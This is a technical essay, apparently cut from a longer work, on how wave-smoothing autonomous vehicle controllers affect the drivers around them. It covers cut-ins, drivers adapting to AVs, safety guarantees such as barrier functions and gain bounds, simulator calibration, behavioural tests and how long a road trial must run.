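The value of $r$ depends on how the AV drives. A longer gap gives drivers in the next lane more room to move into, and a slower AV gives drivers behind it more reason to pull out, pass and move back in. Both increase $r$, which slows the AV further. This cycle can stop if drivers no longer have a reason to change lanes, because each car that moves in front of the AV leaves space in the lane it came from. The AV can also become a slow-moving obstacle that everyone goes around.

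The delay is only partly a loss to traffic, because the drivers who cut in gain a place and free up room in the lane they left. This fits the simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, in which lane changes improved throughput but usually reduced the fuel saving. The extra braking and the disturbance to both lanes are still losses.

A controller can weaken the loop by accepting the shorter gap for a while, then recovering the distance by accelerating more slowly than its new leader when that car next speeds up. Followers still lose 25 metres, but nobody has to brake for it. The controller can also keep a smaller gap from the start, though it then absorbs less of each wave. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend adding at least 2 metres to the safety buffer of highway AVs in places where people might cut in. This makes sense for avoiding a collision with any one car, but the longer gap may also attract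 more cars to cut in.

The AV in the Waymo clips slowed more after a cut-in than human drivers did, by 2.4 km/h in 2 seconds compared with 1.4. Its deceleration was gentle, about 0.3 m/s² on average, and the statistical effect was small. The study followed the AV for only a few seconds and didn't measure what the drivers behind it did, so it confirms at most the first half of the loop. I expect the second half to be easy to find in longer recordings, because a driver close behind an AV can hardly avoid slowing when it does.

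### How deployment makes a driver model wrong

A driver model fitted to recordings from before a controller's deployment may be accurate when its designers finish it but wrong a year later, because people are now driving around the controller.

A model's predictions can become wrong as the mix of vehicles changes, even if nobody changes their habits. In the truck experiment, a model that ignored vehicle type and was fitted only to data from traffic with 20% trucks would have predicted short gaps 28.5% of the time. At 80% trucks, that prediction would have been off by 10 percentage points, although people followed each type of vehicle exactly as before. A model that includes vehicle type could cover both cases. Chen and colleagues point out that if drivers did change their habits, the model would instead need parameters that depend on how many AVs are on the road.

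Missing data is harder to fix. Very few people leave a 50-metre gap in dense traffic, so recordings from before deployment contain little evidence of how quickly other drivers fill one. The AV will be the first to leave such gaps regularly, and the model will still predict how drivers respond, but by extrapolating from shorter gaps and sparser roads.

Drivers may also learn to take advantage of AVs. A driver who cuts in front of another person risks a horn, a blocked gap or worse. If an AV always gives way, a driver who wants to be in its lane does best to take the gap. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theory argument that this will lead to widespread exploitation, and ask whether AVs should therefore be slightly less predictable.

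Chung and colleagues are more optimistic. They sorted drivers in the Waymo clips into cooperative and uncooperative groups, estimated what each kind of behaviour gained in a lane change, and simulated many repeated encounters. Cooperation increased at every simulated share of automated vehicles. They found that self-interest conflicted with cooperation in only about 4% of lane changes for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver behind. But the estimated gains reflect how people drive now, so the simulation can't include tactics that people haven't yet discovered.

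The problem can be written compactly. Let $\theta(\pi)$ stand for how people drive when the policy $\pi$ is on the road, and let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be how well traffic does. Training finds a policy $\pi_1$ that scores well on

$$J\big(\pi_1,\theta(\text{no AVs})\big)$$

but what the public gets is

$$J\big(\pi_1,\theta(\pi_1)\big)$$

The team can collect new recordings, refit the model and train a second policy $\pi_2$. That may help, but people will then adjust to $\pi_2$. Repeating the process can lead to a policy that suits how people drive around it, or the policy can keep changing each round. Even if it settles, a better policy may exist. A policy that leaves short gaps might look worse against today's drivers but avoid teaching them to cut in, and the team would never discover this by refitting alone.

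How much this matters for waves depends on how many drivers adapt. As shown earlier, shortening the desired time gap from 1.24 to 1 second raised the peak gain of an Interstate 24 driver from 1.010 to 1.016. If only the driver directly behind the AV does this, the 24 followers together amplify a fluctuation by a factor of about 1.27 instead of 1.26. If all 24 do it, the factor is about 1.46. Nearly all the evidence above concerns the car immediately behind an AV, so we can learn a lot from it about tailgating but very little about whether drivers farther back also shorten their gaps. The simulator studies described at the beginning, which raised the share of AVs, come closer to testing this, but their participants drove for only one session.

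### Many cars stopping together

Adaptation takes time, but AVs that share software can change traffic all at once. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets during the same few hours. Because the cars all handled dark junctions the same way, they were liable to get stuck in the same place for the same reason, whereas human drivers would have responded in different ways, some of them bad.

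Average failure rates don't show how often many AVs stop at once. Suppose each AV in a fleet of 100 is stopped by a fault 1% of the time, so that one car is stopped on average. If the faults are independent, five or more cars are stopped together only about 0.3% of the time. If every fault comes from a cause shared by the whole fleet, all 100 cars are stopped together 1% of the time, which can block traffic across a city, and none are stopped the rest of the time.

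Cars in a wave-smoothing fleet can also act alike because they share software and data. The Interstate 24 cars ran the same policy and took target speeds from the same server, which failed on two mornings of the trial and left them without good information. A server that wrongly reported a jam could do more harm, because cars in several lanes would slow unnecessarily at about the same time.

Drivers can normally pass a single slow AV by changing lanes. With 3% AVs and traffic at 15 m/s, each lane would have an AV about every 900 metres, so a driver who passed one would soon come up behind another. These lane changes would produce more cut-ins, and the AVs would respond to them with the same rule.

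## Guarantees: what can be bounded without a correct model of drivers

Some guarantees for the AV itself and the gap in front of it hold however people drive, even as their habits change. Any guarantee for the drivers behind it needs some assumption about how they respond, but that assumption can be much weaker than a correct model of their behavior.

### Rules for the gap ahead

The earlier version of the Interstate 24 controller, which set the AV's acceleration directly, had two hand-written rules that could override its neural network. One was a failsafe that braked at 3 m/s² when the gap became too short. A common measure of danger is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. But two cars 1 metre apart at 30 m/s have no closing speed, so by this measure they are perfectly safe. Jang and colleagues fixed this by adding about 13% plus 1 m/s to the AV's speed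 in the calculation. The failsafe braked when the modified time to collision fell to 6 seconds, which happens at a gap of

$$s_{\min}=6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v+1-v_\ell\right]$$

where $v$ is the AV's speed and $v_\ell$ the leader's. With both cars at 30 m/s, this is 30 metres, or a time gap of 1 second.

The other rule made the AV accelerate at 1.5 m/s² if the gap exceeded 120 metres or 6 seconds, whichever was longer. The software also kept the speed between 0 and 35 m/s.

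The failsafe makes a collision less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with the AV at the shortest gap the rule allows, and the leader makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². The leader stops in 56 metres, but the AV, braking at 3 m/s², needs 150 metres and starts only 30 metres behind. With the same braking rates, the rule prevents a collision only below about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Jang and colleagues used it mainly to improve training in simulation, and they note that the real cars had many other failsafes. By contrast, the hand-written controller on the Toyota came with a proof, because its safe speed accounted for how hard both cars could brake.

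The deployed policy couldn't apply either rule because it didn't receive the distance to the leader. Training penalized very short or long gaps, which makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. On the road, the team relied on the factory ACC to keep a safe distance and on the limits described earlier to restrict the speed setting.

None of this limits the change in speed that reaches the tenth driver behind the AV. If each driver amplifies a slow fluctuation by 1%, a 1 m/s change in the AV's speed grows to 1.1 m/s by the tenth driver. If each amplifies it by 23%, as the seven cars in the ACC test did, it grows to nearly 8 m/s. The failsafe would act the same way in both cases, since it depends only on the AV and the car ahead.

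The gap-closing rule does limit how much the AV delays the drivers behind it. At 10 m/s, an ordinary Interstate 24 driver in the AV's place would leave a gap of 14 metres. The AV leaves at most about 120, so it is at most about 106 metres further back than that driver would be. Once traffic settles, the same limit applies to everyone behind the AV, which means each of them is delayed by at most about 11 seconds. This holds however strongly they amplify the AV's speed changes, as long as they eventually return to their usual gaps and nobody cuts in. A driver behind several AVs could be delayed that much by each one.

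### A cap on growth

Speed fluctuations have no such limit unless we assume something about the followers. Some conceivable driver would stop in response to even the smallest change the AV passes back. Even an AV that holds a constant speed can't prevent this, because the driver behind may brake for no reason.

An upper limit $k$ on every follower's gain, at all frequencies, is enough to get a bound. If the AV's own gain is $g$, the fluctuation after $N$ followers is at most $g\,k^N$ times its size ahead of the AV, because gains multiply. The AV can therefore offset the followers' amplification if $g$ is below $1/k^N$.

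| Largest gain of any follower | Growth over 24 followers | AV's gain must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 1.03 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 1.05 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 1.10 | 9.8 | 0.10 |

The bound needs no formula for how people drive, but it is very sensitive to the cap. The difference between a cap of 1.01 and one of 1.03 would be hard to detect in a recording of two cars, yet it raises the share of the fluctuation that the AV must remove from a fifth to half. In the 40-second wave used earlier, where the leader's speed varies by 2 m/s, the AV's gap would have to vary by at least 6.5 metres either way instead of 2.7. With a cap of 1.10, the AV would have to drive at an almost constant speed, so it would need to know the right speed very accurately. On the test track, an error of 0.5 m/s was enough to bring a wave back.

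People also add fluctuations of their own. If each follower adds at most $w$ to what they pass on, and $e_0$ is the size of the AV's own fluctuation, the last follower's is at most

$$e_N\le k^N e_0+w\,\frac{k^N-1}{k-1}$$

Size here means the root-mean-square deviation from the steady speed, so a brief dip can be deeper. With $k=1.03$ and $w=0.1$ m/s, the second term is 3.4 m/s even behind a perfectly steady AV. The deviation reaches that value only if all 24 drivers waver in step. If they waver independently, the total is at most about 0.7 m/s.

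Capping every driver's gain is also stricter than necessary, because one tailgater matters little if the other 23 drivers are calm. Suppose, for illustration, that growth per driver averages 1% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the designer assumes that all 24 drivers are as bad as the worst 5%, the AV's gain must be below 0.24. To cover 95% of random groups of 24, it only has to be below 0.62. But this calculation assumes that drivers vary independently. If they all shorten their gaps because AVs have become common, their gains rise together, and keeping the AV's gain below 0.62 no longer covers 95% of groups.

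### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula for a safety margin that a controller has to keep above zero. One simple margin is the gap minus the distance the car covers in $\tau$ seconds:

$$m=s-\tau v$$

The controller must keep $\dot m\ge-\gamma m$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin can then shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can approach zero but never cross it. For an AV with acceleration $u$, this works out to

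$$u\le\frac{v_\ell-v+\gamma\,(s-\tau v)}{\tau}$$

Suppose an AV is travelling at 15 m/s behind a leader at 13 m/s, with $\tau=1$ second and $\gamma=1$ per second. With a gap of 20 metres, the AV may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², so the condition barely restricts the policy. With a gap of 16 metres, the AV must brake at 1 m/s² or more. A program called a safety filter changes the policy's proposed acceleration as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

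This guarantee needs no model of people, because the AV can measure every quantity in the formula, but it does need strong enough brakes. If the margin is zero and the leader is 10 m/s slower, the AV has to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

Followers are harder to protect because the AV's acceleration affects them only through the drivers in between. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and Molnar, 2023) addresses this by requiring each follower's margin to be at least as large as the AV's, so that if the AV's margin is positive, every follower's is too. The AV can act on this requirement immediately by speeding up, which reduces its own margin and makes room behind it.

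The two kinds of constraint can therefore conflict. The AV's own safety limits its acceleration, while a follower's safety can require it to accelerate. When this happens, Yu and colleagues give priority to the AV's safety and let the filter violate the followers' constraints at a penalty, partly because real drivers may not match the assumed model.

This formulation doesn't suit wave-smoothing cars very well. At 15 m/s, an AV with a 50-metre gap has a margin of 35 metres by the formula above, and an ordinary driver 21 metres behind it has a margin of only 6 metres. The follower's constraint fails even though nothing has gone wrong, and the formula then requires the AV to close the gap it needs for smoothing. The main simulations avoid the problem because every car starts 20 metres behind the one ahead.

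Yu and colleagues assume that the followers obey a known car-following model and report their speeds and gaps by radio. They tested their filter in simulation with one AV and two followers. The AV's basic controller was designed to smooth traffic, so it braked less when the leader braked at 6 m/s² for 3.3 seconds, and the AV hit the leader. The AV also hit the leader when the second follower suddenly sped up, because the controller responded by speeding up too. Adding the filter prevented both collisions.

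These results assumed unlimited braking and acceleration. With a realistic limit of 7 m/s², the AV hit the braking leader again. A longer $\tau$ prevented this collision, but the longest value tested left the speeding follower less room for error in the other scenario.

Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put a similar filter around a learned policy. They made the filter part of the network during training, so the policy learned to drive with it. The AV isn't assumed to know in advance how its followers drive, so it estimates a linear rule for each one from observation and uses a second neural network to correct that rule's errors.

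Their test was a simulated line of five cars with the AV in the middle.

| Event | Policy without filter | Filter only | Filter and learned driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² | collision | not tested separately | no collision |
| The car directly behind speeds up | collision | no collision | no collision |
| The last car speeds up | collision | collision | no collision |

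The last row is good evidence that learning how the followers drive can help. But while the abstract describes a "system-level safety guarantee", the results section describes safety for the followers as "not guaranteed but rather enhanced". The minimum time gap was only 0.3 seconds, so "safe" here means little more than avoiding a collision. The AV's own guarantee is not entirely free of driver models either, since the filter uses an estimate of the leader's acceleration to stay within the limits of the brakes. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) covers several cooperating AVs and has the same ambitious goal of keeping every vehicle behind the first AV safe at all times.

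A designer can also use an imperfect driver model if its error has a known limit. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (Zhao, Molnar and Yu, 2024) studies a pair of AVs with human drivers between them, and treats the model's error for each driver as an extra acceleration $d_i$. If $d_i$ never exceeds a limit $D$, the filter can allow for the worst case by making the AV accelerate by up to $D$ more than the model alone would require. The AV can compensate for an error of 0.5 m/s². But if the model predicts braking at 4 m/s² and the driver doesn't brake because they are looking at a phone, the error is 4 m/s², and an AV in dense traffic has no room to accelerate that hard. The limit must therefore either exclude distracted drivers or be too large for the AV to compensate for.

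### Forecasts from recorded traffic

Another approach skips the driver model and forecasts directly from data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *DeeP-LCC*, record the speed of every vehicle in a line, together with the AVs' gaps and accelerations. If drivers respond in a linear and consistent way, and the recording is varied enough, any short stretch of traffic is a weighted sum of recorded stretches:

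$$\begin{bmatrix}H_{\text{past}}\\ H_{\text{future}}\end{bmatrix}c=\begin{bmatrix}\text{last few seconds}\\ \text{next few seconds}\end{bmatrix}$$

Each column of $H$ holds one recorded stretch, split into a beginning and a continuation. The controller looks for weights $c$ such that the weighted sum of the beginnings matches what has just happened. Applying the same weights to the continuations gives the forecast. Different weights correspond to different AV accelerations. The controller picks the accelerations that give the smallest speed fluctuations and the gentlest control, carries out the first step, and repeats the calculation.

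The method guarantees that each AV's gap stays within set limits, as long as some acceleration satisfies them. It doesn't guarantee this for followers, because the recorded data don't include their gaps. In simulations of emergency braking with 25% AVs, Wang and colleagues report up to 24.7% less fuel use than with all human drivers. The controller performed about as well as a standard one that had an accurate linear model of the drivers.

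Assuming that people respond linearly is still a model, though a less obvious one. It can be a good approximation near a steady speed, but the Interstate 24 drivers amplify slow fluctuations at 10 m/s and hardly do so at 20 m/s, so a recording made at one speed would be misleading at the other. *Robust Nonlinear Data-Driven Predictive Control for Mixed Vehicle Platoons via Koopman Operator* (2025) also objects that human responses are strongly nonlinear. It describes these responses with a larger set of variables that do behave linearly, and calculates every state the vehicles could reach given the possible errors.

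The gap limits also apply to the forecast gap, not the actual gap. *Privacy-Preserving Data-Enabled Predictive Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic* (2022) assumes that the first vehicle in the line will hold the steady speed from now on. If that vehicle brakes instead, the actual gap will be shorter than forecast.

These controllers also need a lot of communication. In *Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control for Dissipating Stop-and-Go Waves* (2022), a cloud server collects every vehicle's speed and controls the AVs. The server in the Interstate 24 trial had a much simpler task and still failed on two mornings.

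### Fewer AVs, less margin

Bounds like $g\,k^N$ can be too cautious, which costs money if it means putting more AVs on the road. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, look for the smallest number of AVs needed to stabilise traffic on a ring. The usual method requires the product of all the gains to be at most 1 at every frequency. Bahavarnia and Taha require only that no pattern of disturbance on the ring grows over time, which is the exact condition for stability there. This condition is easier to meet because only some frequencies fit around a ring.

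| Human drivers | AVs needed, usual condition | AVs needed, exact condition |
|---|---|---|
| 24, identical | 5 | 4 |
| 24, responses vary by up to 15% | 6 | 5 |
| 12, responses vary by up to 5% | 3 | 1 |

In the last case, the penetration rate falls from 20% to 7.7%, but cars stray 28% further from their steady positions and the stability radius falls by 92%, from 0.0186 to 0.0014. This radius is the smallest change to the equations of motion that would bring the traffic to the edge of instability. A 5% change in how strongly one driver responds to the gap alters an entry in those equations by about 0.05. That needn't cause a wave, because the radius measures the most damaging change possible, which drivers may not be able to produce. But a radius of 0.0014 is a very small margin for a method that assumes the designer knows every driver's responses.

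The saving also depends on the road being a ring. On an open road, even the Interstate 24 drivers meet the exact condition without any AVs, although they amplify slow fluctuations.

In Bahavarnia and Taha's example, a single AV stabilises the ring but would not stop a fluctuation with a 14-second period from growing on an open road. Their average driver amplifies this fluctuation by 2.4%, so 12 of them amplify it by 33%, while the AV reduces it by 10%. On an open road, it would therefore reach the last driver 20% larger than it was ahead of the AV. With the three AVs from the stricter solution, it would arrive 13% smaller.

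### Checking a neural network

It is hard to tell from a neural network's weights how it will drive, but some guarantees don't depend on the weights. The speed setting on the Interstate 24 cars could never go below 20 mph, so on an empty road even a network with random weights would have kept the car at roughly 20 mph or more. This guarantee is weak, because a driver stuck behind a car going 20 mph for the whole 7.2-mile route would take 22 minutes, compared with 7 at 65 mph.

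A safety filter works the same way for any network. Zhou and colleagues treat their policy as a black box and rely on the filter for safety, so their guarantee doesn't cover how well the policy smooths traffic.

Software can also prove limits on the output of the network itself, by taking a range for each input and calculating the range of possible values after each layer. For the earlier Interstate 24 controller, such a calculation might prove that the network never accelerates the car when it is close to a much slower leader. A proof for the deployed network would have to include the factory ACC, and the team had only an approximate model of that.

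A designer can also check the AV's gain. If the network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, the designer can calculate its slopes at each steady speed and use them to find $g$, as for any car-following model. The slopes don't capture the deployed policy's switches between gap settings, so the designer would have to measure the response during those switches in tests.

Together, these methods could establish $g$, the AV's factor in the bound $g\,k^N$. No analysis of the network can determine $k$, because it depends on the drivers behind the AV.

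### Lane changes and new habits

All the methods above assume a single lane and a fixed order of cars, so a cut-in can immediately put the AV outside the conditions of its guarantee. In a typical cut-in from the Waymo recordings, a car doing 52 km/h moved in 7.6 metres ahead of an AV doing about 45 km/h. With $\tau=1$ second and $\gamma=1$ per second, the barrier formula would make the AV brake at 2.9 m/s², even though the new car is pulling away. The real AVs slowed at about 0.3 m/s². The earlier Interstate 24 failsafe wouldn't have braked at all, because it takes closing speed into account. A rule that looks more cautious for the AV can therefore be worse for the driver behind, because it brakes harder.

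| Guarantee | After a lane change | If drivers change their habits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the AV's speed setting | holds | holds |
| Safe distance to the car ahead | lapses until the gap reopens | holds |
| Limit on delay from the gap-closing rule | each cut-in can add delay | holds if people still return to steady gaps |
| Cap on growth, $g\,k^N$ | doesn't cover the new disturbance | holds while everyone stays under the cap |
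| Barrier constraints for followers | fail until the AV identifies the new order | need an updated driver model |
| Forecast from recorded traffic | describes a different line of cars | needs new recordings |

*Virtual Rings on Highways* suggests that people are less likely to overtake an AV that responds to the traffic behind it, because it takes their interests into account. That may be true if the ride is noticeably smoother, but the driver behind can't see what the AV is responding to.

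Controllers can follow gradual changes in drivers' habits by estimating those habits on the road. *Safe Optimal Interactions Between Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2023) describes a controller that continually updates its estimate of how the human drivers behave and uses it in the barrier functions. This should work for habits that show up in ordinary driving, such as a shorter time gap. It helps much less with rare behaviour, because observing a particular driver cruise does not reveal how they respond to an emergency stop.

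For the driver directly behind, a much simpler guarantee may be more useful. Suppose the AV slows by $\Delta$ m/s, and the follower does exactly the same $t_r$ seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by

$$\Delta\,t_r$$

An AV that slows by 3 m/s in front of someone who takes 2 seconds to react uses up 6 metres of that person's gap. If a rear-facing sensor measures an 18-metre gap, the AV can slow by up to 9 m/s without forcing the follower to react in under 2 seconds or brake harder than the AV. This limit assumes only a maximum reaction time and a follower who brakes at least as hard as the AV. It still holds after a lane change or a change in driver habits, because the AV measures the new gap. It can't cover emergencies, when the AV must brake for the car ahead regardless of the gap behind, but most of a wave-smoothing car's slowdowns are optional, and the limit could apply to all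 of those.

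## Testing a controller before deployment

Limiting an AV's optional slowdowns protects the driver directly behind it. The effect on drivers further back depends on how strongly people amplify speed changes, so testers have to measure it. Tests of the AV's own conduct would miss it. In the line of seven ACC cars described earlier, the last car lost half its speed even though the first would have passed almost any such test.

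### What to record, and how far back

| Measure | Whose | Harm it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking in each slowdown | the first, fifth, tenth and last driver behind the AV | a gentle slowdown that grows along the line |
| Shortest time gap | the driver behind, and anyone who cuts in | tailgating and risky lane changes |
| Extra travel time | everyone behind, and drivers waiting on ramps | a blocked ramp, or an AV that holds up its lane |
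| Speed variation | cars ahead of the AV, behind it and in the next lane | waves that grow, or that move to another lane |

People also brake too hard and hold each other up, so each figure needs a comparison with similar traffic in which a person drives in the AV's place. The results should include the worst-off few per cent of drivers as well as the average, because the average could improve even if the controller caused another blocked ramp.

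These measurements must cover a long stretch of road. At 10 m/s, each of the simulated Interstate 24 drivers takes up about 19 metres, including a 5-metre car, so the 24 drivers behind an AV stretch back about 470 metres. A 40-second fluctuation takes the 33 seconds mentioned earlier to reach the last of them. If 1% of vehicles are AVs, the line behind each is about 1.9 km long and the fluctuation takes more than two minutes to reach the end. A 9.1-second Waymo clip would end after about six drivers had responded. The AV's sensors can't detect most of the line, so a test needs roadside cameras or GPS units in the followers' cars.

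Amplification is easier to measure in a long line of cars, because differences in gain that are too small to detect between two cars add up over 24.

### Tuning a simulator to real traffic

Simulation is the cheapest way to start testing, but it is useful only if the simulated drivers behave enough like real ones. Researchers usually adjust a simulator to match either overall traffic measures, such as speeds and volumes, or the behaviour of individual drivers. In *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to match both, using half an hour of data that one automated vehicle recorded about itself and the vehicles around it on 10 km of expressway in Changchun, China.

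The method first adjusts how many vehicles enter from each road until the AV's average speed and the traffic density are about right. It then finds the ten driver settings that most affect accuracy and searches for values that reproduce the average time gap of surrounding vehicles, the space that the AV leaves when it changes lanes, the space that its neighbours leave, and the number of cut-ins in front of the AV.

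The new method's total error at the level of individual vehicles was 83.5% lower than that of an existing method, which matched only overall traffic and so was bound to do badly on this measure. The gains came from lane changes and cut-ins, while time gaps did not improve significantly. The new method did slightly worse on the speed and volume of traffic, partly because changing the drivers in its second stage disturbs the traffic flow matched in the first.

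The remaining errors ranged from 9 to 27%, depending on the measure. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a 27% error in reproducing interactions led to errors of up to 31% in estimates of how well traffic moved, and a 20% error led to errors of up to 135% in estimates of safety. A simulator with errors this large could still reveal a blocked ramp, but I wouldn't trust it to distinguish a 2% delay from no delay.

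A simulator can also match the average time gap exactly and still be wrong about waves. The steady gap of an IDM driver doesn't depend on the maximum acceleration $a$, but the gain does. At 10 m/s, an Interstate 24 driver keeps a gap of 14.4 metres whether $a$ is 1.3 or 1.8 m/s², but a line of these drivers amplifies slow fluctuations at the lower value and damps them at the higher one. None of the four targets in the second stage would reveal the difference. A team would have to add the growth of fluctuations along a line of cars as a target, and one AV's recordings don't extend far enough back along the line to measure it.

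The cut-in score is also flawed because it counts a difference of one cut-in as a 100% error, the same as a difference of twenty. Hu and colleagues describe only one half-hour recording, so their accuracy figures measure the simulator's fit to that afternoon's traffic rather than its ability to predict another afternoon's.

### A lane-change model from Interstate 24

Cut-ins are probably the most important interaction to get right for a wave-smoothing AV. The model that Lichtlé and colleagues fitted to Interstate 24 data gives every vehicle, at each time step, a chance of a cut-in that depends on the gap in front of it and its leader's speed. The chance that the leader leaves the lane depends only on the leader's speed. When a cut-in happens, the simulator inserts a car at a random point in the gap, also based on the data, and moves it if the position would be unsafe.

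The lane-change model was used only for testing, so it was a fair test of whether the controller could handle a kind of event absent from its training. When 10% of vehicles were AVs, lane changes reduced the fuel saving from 22% to 16% on the recording with the strongest traffic waves.

But some of the harms discussed earlier can't occur in this simulation. It has only one lane, and the inserted cars simply appear in it, so the test can't measure braking or delay beside the AV. The correction for unsafe positions removes the most dangerous cut-ins. The chance of a cut-in also doesn't depend on the AV's own speed, so an AV that drives slowly behind a fast leader gets no more cut-ins than one that keeps up, if their gaps are equal. The simulation therefore leaves out half of the cut-in loop described earlier.

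A team can't fit a model to habits that drivers haven't formed yet, but it can work out how wrong the model would have to be to matter. In the earlier example, each cut-in forced the AV to fall back 25 metres. If the designers will accept an AV that drives 2% slower than a lane moving at 15 m/s, the acceptable loss is 0.3 m/s, which allows one cut-in every 83 seconds. A road test then only has to establish whether the real rate stays below that, which is much easier than predicting the rate.

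### Drivers the policy hasn't met

Most of the policies described earlier faced the same type of simulated driver in testing as in training. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, also tested policies with different drivers. They trained one policy to merge an AV from a slip road among IDM drivers with standard settings, and another among IDM drivers whose settings varied at random. The desired time gap, for example, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They then tested both policies in three kinds of traffic, including traffic from a more realistic simulator in which nearby vehicles plan their own paths.

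| Traffic in the test | Trained with standard drivers | Trained with varied drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drivers | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Varied drivers | 56.0% | 99.3% |
| More realistic simulator | 95.2% | 98.2% |

The percentages are the share of 1,000 merges in which the AV hit nothing. A policy that looked nearly safe among the drivers it trained with crashed in almost half of its merges when the drivers varied. Differences in top speed mattered most. When Lin and colleagues varied everything else in training but kept top speed fixed, the policy succeeded in only 65% of merges among varied drivers.

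Training with varied drivers has a drawback, since the resulting policy crashed in 8% of merges among the standard drivers. It also earned a lower average reward than the other policy in the realistic simulator, although it crashed less. The reward included penalties for merging too close to another car, for jerky driving, for stopping and for making the driver behind brake, so the safer policy must have done worse on at least some of these. Lin and colleagues don't report the penalties separately. The AV may have become safer partly by making other people brake, and a success rate that counts only the AV's collisions would be higher as a result.

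The traffic was also too light for stop-and-go waves, at about 16 vehicles per kilometre, or more than 60 metres of road per car. The same approach could test a wave-smoothing policy in dense traffic if the team varied the settings that control amplification, mainly $a$ and the time gap, and recorded the last driver's speed. Some of the test drivers should follow a different formula, because the IDM cannot represent a driver who looks away from the road, whatever its settings.

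### A driving test for automated vehicles

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing standards check whether a vehicle's parts and software work, and that tests should also check how it behaves around other people. The proposed assessment tests the AV from the outside, as a black box, so it could work for any learned policy.

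The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios, such as a cut-in, a pedestrian crossing the road and a merge into a roundabout. These scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving Liu and colleagues studied. Each scenario has dozens of cases. They grade the cases by how hard the AV must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard people brake in such situations. The AV gets three attempts at each case and fails the scenario if it crashes in any attempt.

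The paper applies the test to Autoware.Universe, open-source software that controls steering as well as speed. In simulation, the software passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. The paper's introduction gives the number passed as eight, but that is the number failed. The software handled all 40 car-following cases but crashed in 14 of the 46 cut-in cases. On a test track, a Tesla passed all ten cases it attempted, which came from two scenarios.

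The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates how often the AV would crash in ordinary traffic. Crashes are so rare that a realistic simulation would take far too long, so the test makes dangerous behaviour by nearby drivers much more common and then corrects for this. If $P(x)$ is how likely a sequence of events $x$ is in normal traffic and $q(x)$ how likely it is in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

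$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{crash}\mid x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

If a driver runs a red light once in 100,000 crossings and the test raises this to once in 100, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, Liu and colleagues estimated 3 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware.Universe, about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan.

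Their definition of safe behaviour covers some effects on the traffic behind, such as whether hard braking by the AV could cause the next driver to run into it. The licensing test can't check this because the other vehicles hold a constant speed whatever the AV does. The second test can, because its simulated drivers react and are sometimes inattentive.

Neither test measures delay or waves, and Liu and colleagues say that congestion is outside the study's scope and needs its own assessment. They tuned the simulated traffic to match real crash rates, but had no real data to check its density, speeds or waiting times. They also excluded runs in which the AV got stuck. That is reasonable for estimating a crash rate, but a test of the AV's influence on other drivers should count those runs. In one of their examples, the software stopped at a green light and blocked the traffic behind it.

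Making rare events more common in tests would also work well for measuring a controller's influence on other drivers. A tester could include more tailgaters, distracted followers and sudden cut-ins, record the braking ten cars behind the controlled car, and adjust the results to reflect how common each is in real traffic. The results would still depend on knowing those real frequencies, which can change after deployment.

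### How many days a road trial needs

Simulated drivers can only behave in ways that someone has programmed, so the final evidence has to come from real traffic. The obvious experiment, running the AVs on some days and not on others, is hard to interpret because traffic varies a lot from day to day even without an experiment. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans et al., 2024) gives the mean speed on Interstate 24 for each of six mornings, all in the two weeks after the 100-car trial.

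| Morning in 2022 | Mean speed (mph) |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 22 November | 36.55 |
| Monday 28 November | 36.82 |
| Tuesday 29 November | 27.33 |
| Wednesday 30 November | 27.38 |
| Thursday 1 December | 29.60 |
| Friday 2 December | 38.49 |

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 5.1 mph. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

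$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

days with the AVs and the same number without. For a change of 1 mph, that comes to roughly 400 days of each, or more than three years of weekdays. A trial with three days of each could reliably detect only a change of about 12 mph, more than a third of the average speed.

The calculation is only illustrative. The first morning fell in a holiday week, since Thanksgiving was on 24 November, and six days are far too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If daily speeds follow a bell curve, the data are consistent with a standard deviation anywhere from about 3 to 13 mph, so the test would need between 160 and 2,500 days of each kind.

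Part of the variation may be a weekly pattern. Speeds on the three midweek mornings after the holiday varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.3 mph. If that were typical, a trial comparing only midweek days would need about 26 days in each condition. But three consecutive days, picked after looking at the data, are weak evidence, and the Tuesday before Thanksgiving was 9 mph faster than the Tuesday after. Fuel use or hard braking might vary less than speed, and a team should measure their variation before deciding how long to run its trial.

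### Switching the controller on and off

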